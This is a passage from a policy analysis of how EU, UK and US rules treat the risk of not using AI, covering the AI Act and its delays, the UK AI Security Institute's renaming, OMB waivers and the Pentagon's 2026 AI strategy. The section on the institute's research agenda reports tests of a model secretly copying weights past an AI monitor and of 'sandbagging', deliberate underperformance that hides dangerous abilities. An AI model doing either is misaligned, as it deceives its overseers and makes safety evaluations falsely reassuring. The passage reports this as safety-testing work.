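| 15 cents per dollar | Additional opportunity costs of outpatient visits in the United States | Not about AI |
| £10 million a year | Opportunity costs in Britain's National Health Service | Not about AI |

The Italian estimate is the only one that measures underuse of AI. The estimated loss, one to two per cent of Italy's gross domestic product (GDP), is roughly €20–40 billion a year. Pagallo and colleagues put Italian health spending at about 9% of GDP, so the loss would equal 11–22% of the health budget. For comparison, the OECD estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries best prepared for it. At that rate, an entire economy would need about two to eight years to gain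 as much as Italy is supposedly losing in health care alone.

The comparison is rough, because the Italian figure includes things that GDP doesn't measure well, such as time on waiting lists and pollution from unnecessary journeys. It also includes the costs of modernising public agencies and training their staff. Under Pagallo and colleagues' definition, these costs should reduce the net benefit of adopting AI. If the estimate adds them to the loss instead, it is too high, but readers can't check this without seeing the calculation.

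The emergency figure also has a baseline problem. Even if nine in ten patients didn't need to come, a telephone advice line or longer opening hours at local surgeries might have kept many of them away without AI. If an AI system wrongly told a few people with heart attacks to stay at home, one would have to subtract that harm from the benefit.

Pagallo and colleagues acknowledge that research on the cost of underusing AI in medicine is "in its infancy", and that neither the OECD nor the European Parliament had published an estimate. They expect the cost to vary between countries and branches of medicine, and want separate studies for each. That is a good suggestion, but it fits poorly with their conclusion that underuse is "a human tragedy" that no country can afford.

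They also have trouble separating good reasons for not using AI from bad ones. They blame underuse partly on reluctant professionals and public distrust of "black boxes", systems whose results are hard to explain. But they acknowledge that the most powerful AI methods are hard to explain, and that small changes in the input can completely change the results, with potentially fatal consequences. A doctor may therefore be right to refuse to rely on such a system.

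In one of their examples, a system that advised on treatment gave doctors good reason to ignore it by interrupting them too often. A research team tracked how often alerts appeared and how often doctors followed them, then changed the system in response to feedback. The number of alerts fell and doctors used the tool more. Urging doctors to trust AI would not have fixed the excessive interruptions.

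Surveys of attitudes don't show how much AI goes unused, either. In a 2019 survey, 81% of French university hospitals called AI a very important subject and 57% saw its arrival as very positive, while 24% said it wasn't a real priority for them. The survey predates ChatGPT, and a hospital can consider AI important without having found a product worth buying.

Regulators can sometimes shorten the delay without lowering their standards. The developers of CURATE.AI, a Singaporean system that helps choose combinations of drugs, involved the medical regulator from the beginning. It answered their questions quickly, and the project moved from the laboratory to a hospital in a very short time in 2020. Pagallo and colleagues report one clinical result, a good outcome for a cancer patient whom earlier treatment hadn't helped. The case is a useful example of how to organise approval, but very weak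 evidence of how many patients benefit.

### Where benefits enter the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do. As the OECD summarises it, the Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour or personal traits. It permits high-risk uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, but imposes duties including risk management and technical documentation. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves most other systems, such as spam filters, unregulated.

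Article 3 defines risk only in terms of harm, so a hospital that leaves an excellent diagnostic system unused creates no risk under the Act and breaks no rule. Pagallo and Durante observed in 2022 that national law in most member states also places no enforceable obligation on governments to tackle underuse.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, does consider benefits when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. To add software that sets the price of home insurance, for example, it would have to show under Article 7 that the software belongs to an area the list already covers, such as essential services, and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. It would judge that risk by eleven criteria. Most concern harm, for instance whether people can avoid the system and whether its effects are reversible, but one is the size and likelihood of the benefits to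 individuals, groups or society.

The Act gives no weights for these criteria, so a large benefit could keep a borderline use off the list. Once a use is on the list, its benefits alone aren't enough to remove it. The Commission has to conclude that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removal wouldn't reduce the overall level of protection.

Article 46 deals with emergencies. Makers of high-risk systems normally have to complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses it. A national authority can allow earlier use for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life, health, the environment, or important industry and infrastructure. During a catastrophic flood, for example, it could let rescue services use a new system for ranking emergency calls before the assessment was finished. If the threat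 to life is imminent, the rescue services can start first and request permission during or after use. If the authority refuses, they have to stop immediately and discard the results.

Under Article 46, an authority can temporarily permit the use of a system before the paperwork is finished, but only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. This prevents some harm from delay. It doesn't let people use a system that fails those requirements on the grounds that doing nothing would be worse.

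Article 5 comes closest to counting inaction as a risk. It generally bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but allows exceptions for purposes such as finding an abducted child or preventing a terrorist attack. Before using the system, the police must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they didn't use it. They must weigh that harm against the consequences of using it for everyone's rights and freedoms. One of the Act's most restrictive provisions therefore requires an explicit comparison between using AI and not using it, which the Act does not require of hospitals or schools.

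### The Digital Omnibus: more time and a new ban

In 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act before it had taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on July 27, as the National Law Review reported that month. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems as follows:

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | August 2026 | December 2027 |
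| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued mainly that Europe wasn't ready. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and many member states hadn't set up the authorities and testing arrangements that the Act requires. Companies would have had to guess what the rules meant and spend more on compliance than lawmakers had expected. The Commission first wanted the duties to begin once the standards and other support were available, with the new dates as a final deadline. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which made planning easier.

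Officials also wanted to help European companies compete. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said rigid rules were holding companies back, especially start-ups and small businesses. Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on the European economy had shaped the Commission's agenda, had called for pausing the rules for high-risk systems until their drawbacks were clearer. More than 40 companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

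Critics objected that the delay left people unprotected in the areas lawmakers had judged most dangerous. In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions attacked the Commission's wider plans for digital law as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the aim of simplifying the rules but were concerned about the delay, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

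The delay also has a lasting effect because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software in 2027 may therefore avoid duties that would have applied under the original timetable, even after December 2027. The postponement could still affect an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects in 2029.

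Fear of underuse was one reason for the delay, but mostly indirectly. Officials talked about innovation, costs and competitiveness, and they were mainly concerned about companies that make or sell AI. They didn't estimate how many patients, pupils or job applicants would lose a benefit if the rules began on time. A month earlier, in October 2025, the Commission had addressed low use more directly in its Apply AI Strategy, which set aside about €1 billion to encourage adoption. At the time, about 13.5% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI.

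Postponement could increase use where legal uncertainty is the obstacle. A hospital may hesitate to buy a diagnostic system without knowing whether it will be legal, and waiting for clear standards makes sense in that case. But the delay also prolongs the uncertainty, and it does nothing about poor infrastructure or low investment, two of the causes of underuse in the Parliament's 2020 article. It might worsen distrust, another of those causes, if a badly designed system harms people in the meantime. The best defence of the delay is that companies can't follow standards that don't exist.

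The same law made the Act stricter about one kind of misuse. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude images, and AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material. Pressure for a ban grew after users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real women and children around the beginning of the year.

Lawmakers had little reason to worry about underuse, because an app that undresses people without their consent has almost no benefit. General image generators are a harder case because the same model can illustrate a textbook and produce a fake nude. In its negotiating position, the Parliament proposed exempting systems with effective safeguards against such images. That would keep useful generators available and give their makers a strong reason to prevent this abuse.

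## The United Kingdom: an institute renamed from safety to security

Britain handles the dangers of AI separately from the benefits of using it. Government scientists test advanced models for danger, while a plan for economic growth promotes their use. In February 2025 the government renamed the scientists' institute from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and narrowed the range of harms it studies. The institute kept studying loss of control over AI but stopped studying bias. The growth plan still covers missed benefits, but doesn't treat them as a risk.

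### What the announcement included and left out

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons first among the institute's concerns, followed by cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and the institute would assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

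The press release doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control, but the minister's speech that day does, so someone who read only the press release could conclude that the institute now dealt only with misuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic and something to avoid "at all costs". Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) repeated a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

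"Security" in this sense therefore groups harms by how severe they are and whether they threaten the country, not by their source. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had listed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, but Kyle dropped bias from the institute's work and kept loss of control.

### Did the research change?

Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". In a video report by Brooksl, he said he wanted to be "honest with the public" about what the institute was already doing. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

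They were mostly right, except about bias. When the previous government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to examine everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. After the renaming, the institute published a research agenda, which the industry association techUK (2025) summarised that May. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk:

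| Area | Nearest source of risk | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Misuse | More than 80 automated tests of hacking skills |
| Dual-use science | Misuse | Details withheld as sensitive |
| Criminal misuse | Misuse | Asking models for help with crimes such as embezzlement |
| Autonomous systems | Mostly unintended unsafe outcomes | 50 tasks testing whether a system could copy itself across the internet |
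| Societal resilience | Systemic risk | Tracking overreliance on AI and threats to jobs |
| Human influence | Misuse and unintended outcomes | Experiments on persuasion and emotional attachment to chatbots |

The institute's work on autonomous systems covers risks that the press release left out. In one test, a system has to copy a model's weights while completing a legitimate task, without another AI system noticing. The researchers also study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test and so hides a dangerous ability. Sandbagging could make the institute's other results, including those on weapons and hacking, look falsely reassuring.

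In 2025, the institute dropped bias but expanded its work on systemic risk by adding societal resilience as a new area. This area includes harm to people's health from unreliable AI output, which is far from the usual meaning of "security".

None of the six areas covers forgone benefits. The institute plans to collect data on how businesses and individuals use AI in order to detect emerging risks, though the data could also show where useful systems go unused. One planned study does allow for benefits, because it would test whether people who ask AI for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

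The AI Security Institute's later publications cover a similar range. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has separate chapters on loss of control and societal impacts. Its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes technical work against both misuse and developers losing control, and warns that AI's abilities are growing faster than the means of making it safe. In autumn 2026 the institute featured a study of persuasion and a comparison of hacking skills on its website. In the comparison, two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

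These topics don't show how many staff work on each, so the institute could have shifted its focus towards crime without dropping any other subject. The clearest staffing change was the criminal misuse team. In July 2025 the institute was advertising for someone to lead that work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

### Loss of control returns to the top of the agenda

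By late 2026, ministers were talking about unintended behaviour much more openly than in the original press release. In October the government said it would consider covering loss of control in its planned cyber security law for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also announced work on how to report near misses and how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

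On November 30, Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He was acting partly on advice in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

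Misuse was also on the agenda that day. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes measures against both problems, including reviews of the government's cyber defences and new international standards that the institute would draft. The institute could advise on loss of control because it had kept studying the problem after the renaming.

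### What the government pays for under "AI security"

The renamed institute also received more money. In October 2026 the finance ministry announced an additional £120 million for it, as part of a package that Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, puts at more than £600 million. The HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these items under the heading "AI Security":

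| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Test AI systems, do research and develop technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Use AI to detect biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Strengthen surveillance and develop medical countermeasures |
| Cyber vulnerability centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy |
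| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences |

The items add up to £415 million. About £230 million of that, or 55%, pays mainly for using AI as a defence, nearly twice as much as the new money for the institute. Ministers evidently think the country would be less safe if its defenders didn't use AI. Two pilots had already given them some evidence for this by helping to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems.

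A classification that counted inaction would list those weaknesses as a risk of not using AI, like the preventable breaches in the hypothetical power grid example. The Treasury instead presents the spending as protection against attackers. The label makes little difference here, because the defenders get the money either way. It would matter more for a use of AI with no attacker, such as reading X-rays, which couldn't be funded under a security heading.

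### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Such uses belong to a separate programme, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the government published a month before it renamed the institute. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, led the work for Kyle's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and made 50 recommendations. DSIT says the plan aims to capture AI's opportunities to increase growth and productivity and bring tangible benefits to citizens. Missing those opportunities would thus be an economic failure, whereas the Malaysian scheme lists being left behind alongside malicious use.

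A year later the government had met 38 of the 50 recommendations, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), but only half of those on regulation. It was still working on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under a regulator's supervision. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a summary of the results, measures progress mainly by what the country has put in:

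- Investors had pledged £68 billion since January 2025.
- Computing capacity for AI had risen about tenfold in a year, from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (a measure of computing speed), with a target of 420 by 2030.
- The government had chosen five "AI Growth Zones", areas where it wants companies to build data centres.

These figures are weak evidence of forgone benefits, because a pledge may never turn into a building, and a data centre in Wales may serve customers abroad. The health service now uses AI on a third of chest X-rays, a result that Lewis Silkin singles out and that is closer to what patients would notice. To estimate the forgone benefit, someone would have to compare the illnesses radiologists now detect in the other two-thirds, and how soon, with what doctors would detect using AI.

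Kyle connected the two programmes in Munich, where he called ignoring AI "simply not an option". He argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, so the institute's tests would help growth. The International AI Safety Report makes the same argument. Under it, a country can miss out on the benefits of AI because of poor security, but missing out isn't itself counted as a security failure.

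Kyle also assured companies that testing was not "a barrier to market access". Companies don't need the institute's approval to release a model, which limits its power to cause forgone benefits but also means it can't stop a dangerous release. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a non-binding appeal to companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control.

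### Critics of the new name

The renaming came days after Britain and the United States refused to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) reports that people already suspected the government of losing interest in AI safety. *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (Thian) describes the change as a move away from making AI reliable and ethical and towards fighting crime and attacks. That description doesn't fit the research agenda well, because the institute still does preventive work by testing models before release and telling developers about weaknesses in their safeguards.

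The criticism about bias is stronger. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was among those who objected when the institute dropped the subject. When Kyle announced the change in Munich, he argued that the institute's staff were scientists and shouldn't decide what counts as discrimination. That only partly answers the objection, because scientists can measure whether a model gives women worse medical advice than men and leave politicians to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

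Kyle gave a better reason in his letter to Parliament, that other parts of his department were working on bias. He named a competition that supports technical and social solutions to discrimination, and a programme to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. But he didn't say that either would test the most advanced models before release, as the institute does. If nobody else took over that task, a biased model could reach the public without any government scientist having checked it for bias.

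The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had a different worry. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interprets the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using advanced AI in the military and intelligence services. Such systems have weaknesses that attackers could exploit, so using them could endanger national security. The government described the partnership as a way to assess risks, so the partnership is weak evidence of a plan to deploy them. The warning applies better to the 2026 budget, which funds AI agents for cyber defence.

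### Separate teams under the same ministers

The institute and the growth plan have separate staff and budgets, but they have usually reported to the same people. In February 2025 both belonged to Kyle's department. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services and the economy. The Sovereign AI unit, a separate team from the institute, had negotiated that agreement.

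*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but points out that it has no legal power to demand access and relies on the goodwill of AI companies. The government also wants other things from those companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. There is no sign that this has softened any test result, but officials have a reason to avoid offending companies that can withdraw both their models and their support. A legal right to test models would remove part of the problem.

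In July 2026 Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among other ministries. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the institute moved into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that the business ministry took over AI adoption and preparedness, while the culture ministry got a unit that develops AI tools for government. Ball worries that responsibility is now so dispersed that nobody is in control.

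The two sides have also shared senior staff. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a job that covered economic growth. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan credits Leung with building up the institute and establishing the AI Growth Zones.

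There is a good case for keeping the teams apart. Scientists who test a model for dangerous abilities shouldn't have to worry about an investment target, and if only one team counts the benefits, nobody is likely to count them twice. But somebody then has to compare the two sets of findings. In November 2026, Burnham gave that job to a new cabinet committee, which he will chair and which is supposed to pursue AI's opportunities and manage its risks together. If the committee has to decide whether to delay a medical system, the institute can tell it how easily people get around the safeguards, but the growth plan's pledges and computing figures don't show how many patients would be worse off for waiting.

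## The United States: waivers for agencies and speed in defence

American rules account for the risk of not using AI in two ways. Civilian agencies can waive a safeguard for a particular system if following it would raise the overall risk or obstruct essential work. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared in January 2026 that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfect AI, and applied this judgment to the whole department.

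### Two tests for skipping a safeguard

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created the waiver in March 2024. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, gave agencies until December 1 to adopt minimum safeguards for any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The safeguards included an impact assessment, a test in realistic conditions, an independent evaluation and continued monitoring.

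An agency could waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system if following them would "increase risks to safety or rights overall" or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The agency's chief AI officer decides whether to grant a waiver, in coordination with other officials, and can't delegate the decision. The officer must assess the risks of that system in its particular setting, put the decision in writing and confirm every year that the waiver is still justified. The officer must also report the decision to OMB within 30 days, but the memo doesn't give OMB a veto. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons, as far as the law allows.

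The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 but kept both tests word for word. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, applies them to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, health or access to services.

The first test compares the risks of granting a waiver with the risks of refusing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a veterans' hospital uses AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, and that the independent review will finish three months late. If the tool works, it will find 12 growths in that time that doctors would otherwise miss. If it has a hidden fault, it will falsely reassure doctors, who will miss 20 growths they would have found on their own. If the probability of a fault is *p*, a waiver that keeps the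 tool running leads doctors to find, on average, 12(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 12 − 32*p* more growths. The waiver therefore reduces the overall risk if *p* is below 37.5%.

However, the chief AI officer has to estimate *p* without the review, which is meant to find such faults. Earlier tests might provide an estimate, but an officer who waives several safeguards at once has less evidence for each decision.

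The second test doesn't require the same comparison. Government Executive (2026) lists a voice bot for call centres among the high-impact uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs. To justify a waiver, the department's chief AI officer could argue that switching the bot off would leave too many calls unanswered, without showing that veterans were safer with it. The word "unacceptable" suggests that the officer should weigh something against the disruption, but OMB doesn't specify what. Both memos also make chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, which gives them a reason to see safeguards as impediments.

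Inaction is also considered in rules other than the waiver. Under the 2024 memo, agencies normally had to let people choose a human instead of AI for decisions affecting their rights, but could drop this option if the human alternative would be less fair. OMB now requires impact assessments to cover the effects "of using or not using AI" and to compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing processes. An agency therefore has to state the baseline it is comparing AI against, which few of the bodies that warn about underuse have done.

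In 2024 OMB told agencies not to use AI unless its benefits "meaningfully outweigh the risks". The safeguards in the 2025 memo omit this rule, although agencies now have to consider what they lose by not using a system.

### Few waivers and other ways out

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave all agencies except the intelligence agencies until April 3, 2026 to publish a summary of every waiver. The Department of Defense doesn't have to publish a list of its AI systems, but it must report waivers for those the memo covers. If a system is too sensitive to describe, the agency must still publish how many requirements it waived.

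Very few waivers have appeared. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that most didn't mention waivers in their inventories. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. Its chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department doesn't classify the tool as high-impact, so the review probably wasn't compulsory.

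There seems to be no government-wide total of waivers, and some may be unpublished. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact uses among the 3,611 that agencies reported for 2025. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security account for 169 of the 445, and neither had posted an update when FedScoop checked after the deadline.

Agencies also have other ways to avoid or postpone the safeguards:

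| Way out | Who decides | Condition | Known number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Chief AI officer | The safeguard would raise overall risk or impede critical operations | No total; the Department of Energy has one in use |
| Extension (2024 memo) | OMB | The agency can't comply in time | 206 |
| Pilot (2025 memo) | Chief AI officer | The trial is small and short | 440 pilots, including low-impact ones |
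| Decision that a presumed high-impact use isn't one | Agency official | AI output isn't a principal basis for significant decisions | 110 |

Extensions have mattered much more than waivers. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) identifies 227 uses that affected rights or safety in December 2024. OMB had given 206 of them, or 91%, up to another year to comply. When deciding on extensions, OMB considered how the agency would limit the risks in the meantime and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services. The 2025 memo then moved the deadline to April 2026, sixteen months after the original one. The risk of inaction therefore affected policy, mostly through extensions for nearly all of the agencies' sensitive systems and only rarely through case-by-case waivers.

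The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These may be honest corrections, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for an important decision. But reclassifying a system removes all the compulsory safeguards, while a waiver removes only those it names and must be confirmed every year. In a 2024 Federal News Network interview, a guest had already described waivers and the way agencies define their own systems as the two main ways to escape the rules.

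About seven in ten of the 445 entries have no information about safeguards. OMB required it only for high-impact systems that were fully deployed, so the gaps don't necessarily mean that agencies broke the rule. Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses, the most of any agency. As of April 2026, only 90 of them were deployed, and the agency had filled in the missing fields for all 90.

Waivers may be rare because officials apply the tests strictly. The National Archives will grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Agencies may also prefer easier alternatives. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach.

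### From "responsible speed" to "speed wins"

Neither memo applies to AI in national security systems, which have separate policies. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), President Biden warned that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it acted with "responsible speed". The warning covered both meanings of inaction, because Biden wanted the government to use AI for national security and to ensure that American AI was safe and trustworthy.

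Biden also named deliberate misuse and accidents as sources of risk. The memorandum therefore contains roughly the same three categories as the Malaysian scheme, and it doesn't rank them. It presents safety testing as a way to keep America's lead, and assigns the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models that developers volunteer.

Less than fifteen months later, the defence secretary did rank the risks, telling senior leaders in a strategy dated January 9 to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The strategy describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, in which "speed wins". The comparison with 2024 isn't exact, because Biden's memorandum covered the whole national security establishment and the strategy covers only one department.

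The secretary didn't define "imperfect alignment". The phrase may mean that the department accepts more danger from misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense, where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. But it appears in a passage about how quickly the department learns and adopts AI, so it could also mean that the department accepts imperfect agreement among its own offices, and therefore more confusion among the people who deploy AI.

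One version of the secretary's claim is sensible. No one can guarantee perfect alignment, so a military that waited for it would never use AI, and soldiers might die for lack of good but imperfect tools. RAND's simulation supports a similar argument about driverless cars, but the cars in it were already at least 10% safer than the average human driver when they went on sale. The strategy sets no such minimum for military AI and estimates neither of the risks it compares.

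### What the strategy ordered

The secretary chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it should work:

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes |
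| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Improve AI-enabled simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Develop a method for deploying AI agents in office work |

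Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to first demonstrate the system with its intended users. Within 30 days, the military services, regional commands and defence agencies each had to choose at least three projects beyond the first seven. The services and commands also had to appoint someone to lead AI integration. Officials who refuse to give the department's AI office data it requests have seven days to justify the refusal.

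The secretary also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Newer models may well be more reliable, as the strategy suggests, but the schedule leaves testers at most a month to look for faults that matter in combat.

The strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It also directed officials to remove "blockers" in areas that include testing, certification and security approval, and to judge trade-offs between risks as if the country were at war. The board's waiver power is broader than a civilian chief AI officer's. The officer has to assess the risk of a specific system, satisfy one of two tests and normally publish the reasons, whereas the strategy sets no test for the board and doesn't require it to publish its decisions.

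Within 180 days, contracts had to permit "any lawful use" of AI. Some developers limit what customers may do with their models, and the secretary wanted models without limits that could prevent lawful military uses. In the department's view, such limits can cause harmful inaction, but suppliers see them as safeguards against misuse, and the law may permit uses that suppliers consider too dangerous for the current technology.

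The measures of success also favour speed. The department's AI office must track how fast projects deploy AI, how long each development cycle takes, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission effects. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Serious failures might show up in the data on mission effects, but the strategy doesn't require counts of accidents, near misses or systems withdrawn as unsafe. A commander could also raise the usage figures by using AI where it doesn't help.

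### The policy since January 2026

In June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with a new one, NSPM-11. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the old memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes the new one as an order to adopt AI faster and protect advanced models from theft. The new memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling systems the military depends on. A soldier could die if a company switched off a system during a battle, but the ban could also prevent a company from stopping a system after discovering a dangerous fault. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was exposing Americans to danger.

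Observers disagree about the direction of the policy. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the new memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn towards caution. EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), criticises the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Both may be partly right, since a government can protect its models better against theft while loosening the limits on its own use of them. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, considers trust the central issue.

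The January strategy still appears to be in force. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name did not change the technology or the law. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's head said existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted".

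The most visible result so far is the spread of GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users in July 2026 according to Nextgov, more than half of the staff it is meant to reach. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division use it to streamline their work. The number of users shows that the department can distribute AI quickly, but estimating what a slower introduction would have lost requires knowing how much better the users now do their jobs.

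The US military has also used AI in combat. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury through the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations.

Oversight has grown more slowly. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the task of overseeing responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 the office had filled only 3 of its 10 posts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) takes these figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The shortage may predate the strategy rather than result from it, but it left few people to notice if the department moved too fast.

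In November the website of the renamed AI office listed only two of its leaders, and Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who ran the Maven programme. A former military official told Vincent that, without transparency, there was a real risk of "AI being misused or misapplied". Outsiders can't judge whether the secretary's ranking was right if they don't know who is responsible for the systems or how often they fail.

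### When each side fears falling behind

The main objection to the ranking is that other states can adopt it too. If each treats falling behind as a risk, each has a reason to cut safeguards, which increases the danger for all of them. This risk is structural because no single state could remove most of it by behaving differently.

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep their safeguards on military AI or cut them to move faster. A state that moves faster than its rival gains 3 points of security, and the rival loses 3. If both move equally fast, neither gains an advantage. Each state that cuts its safeguards also makes accidents more likely, for instance a false alarm that starts a war, and this costs both states 2 points. The figures are invented. They lead to these results:

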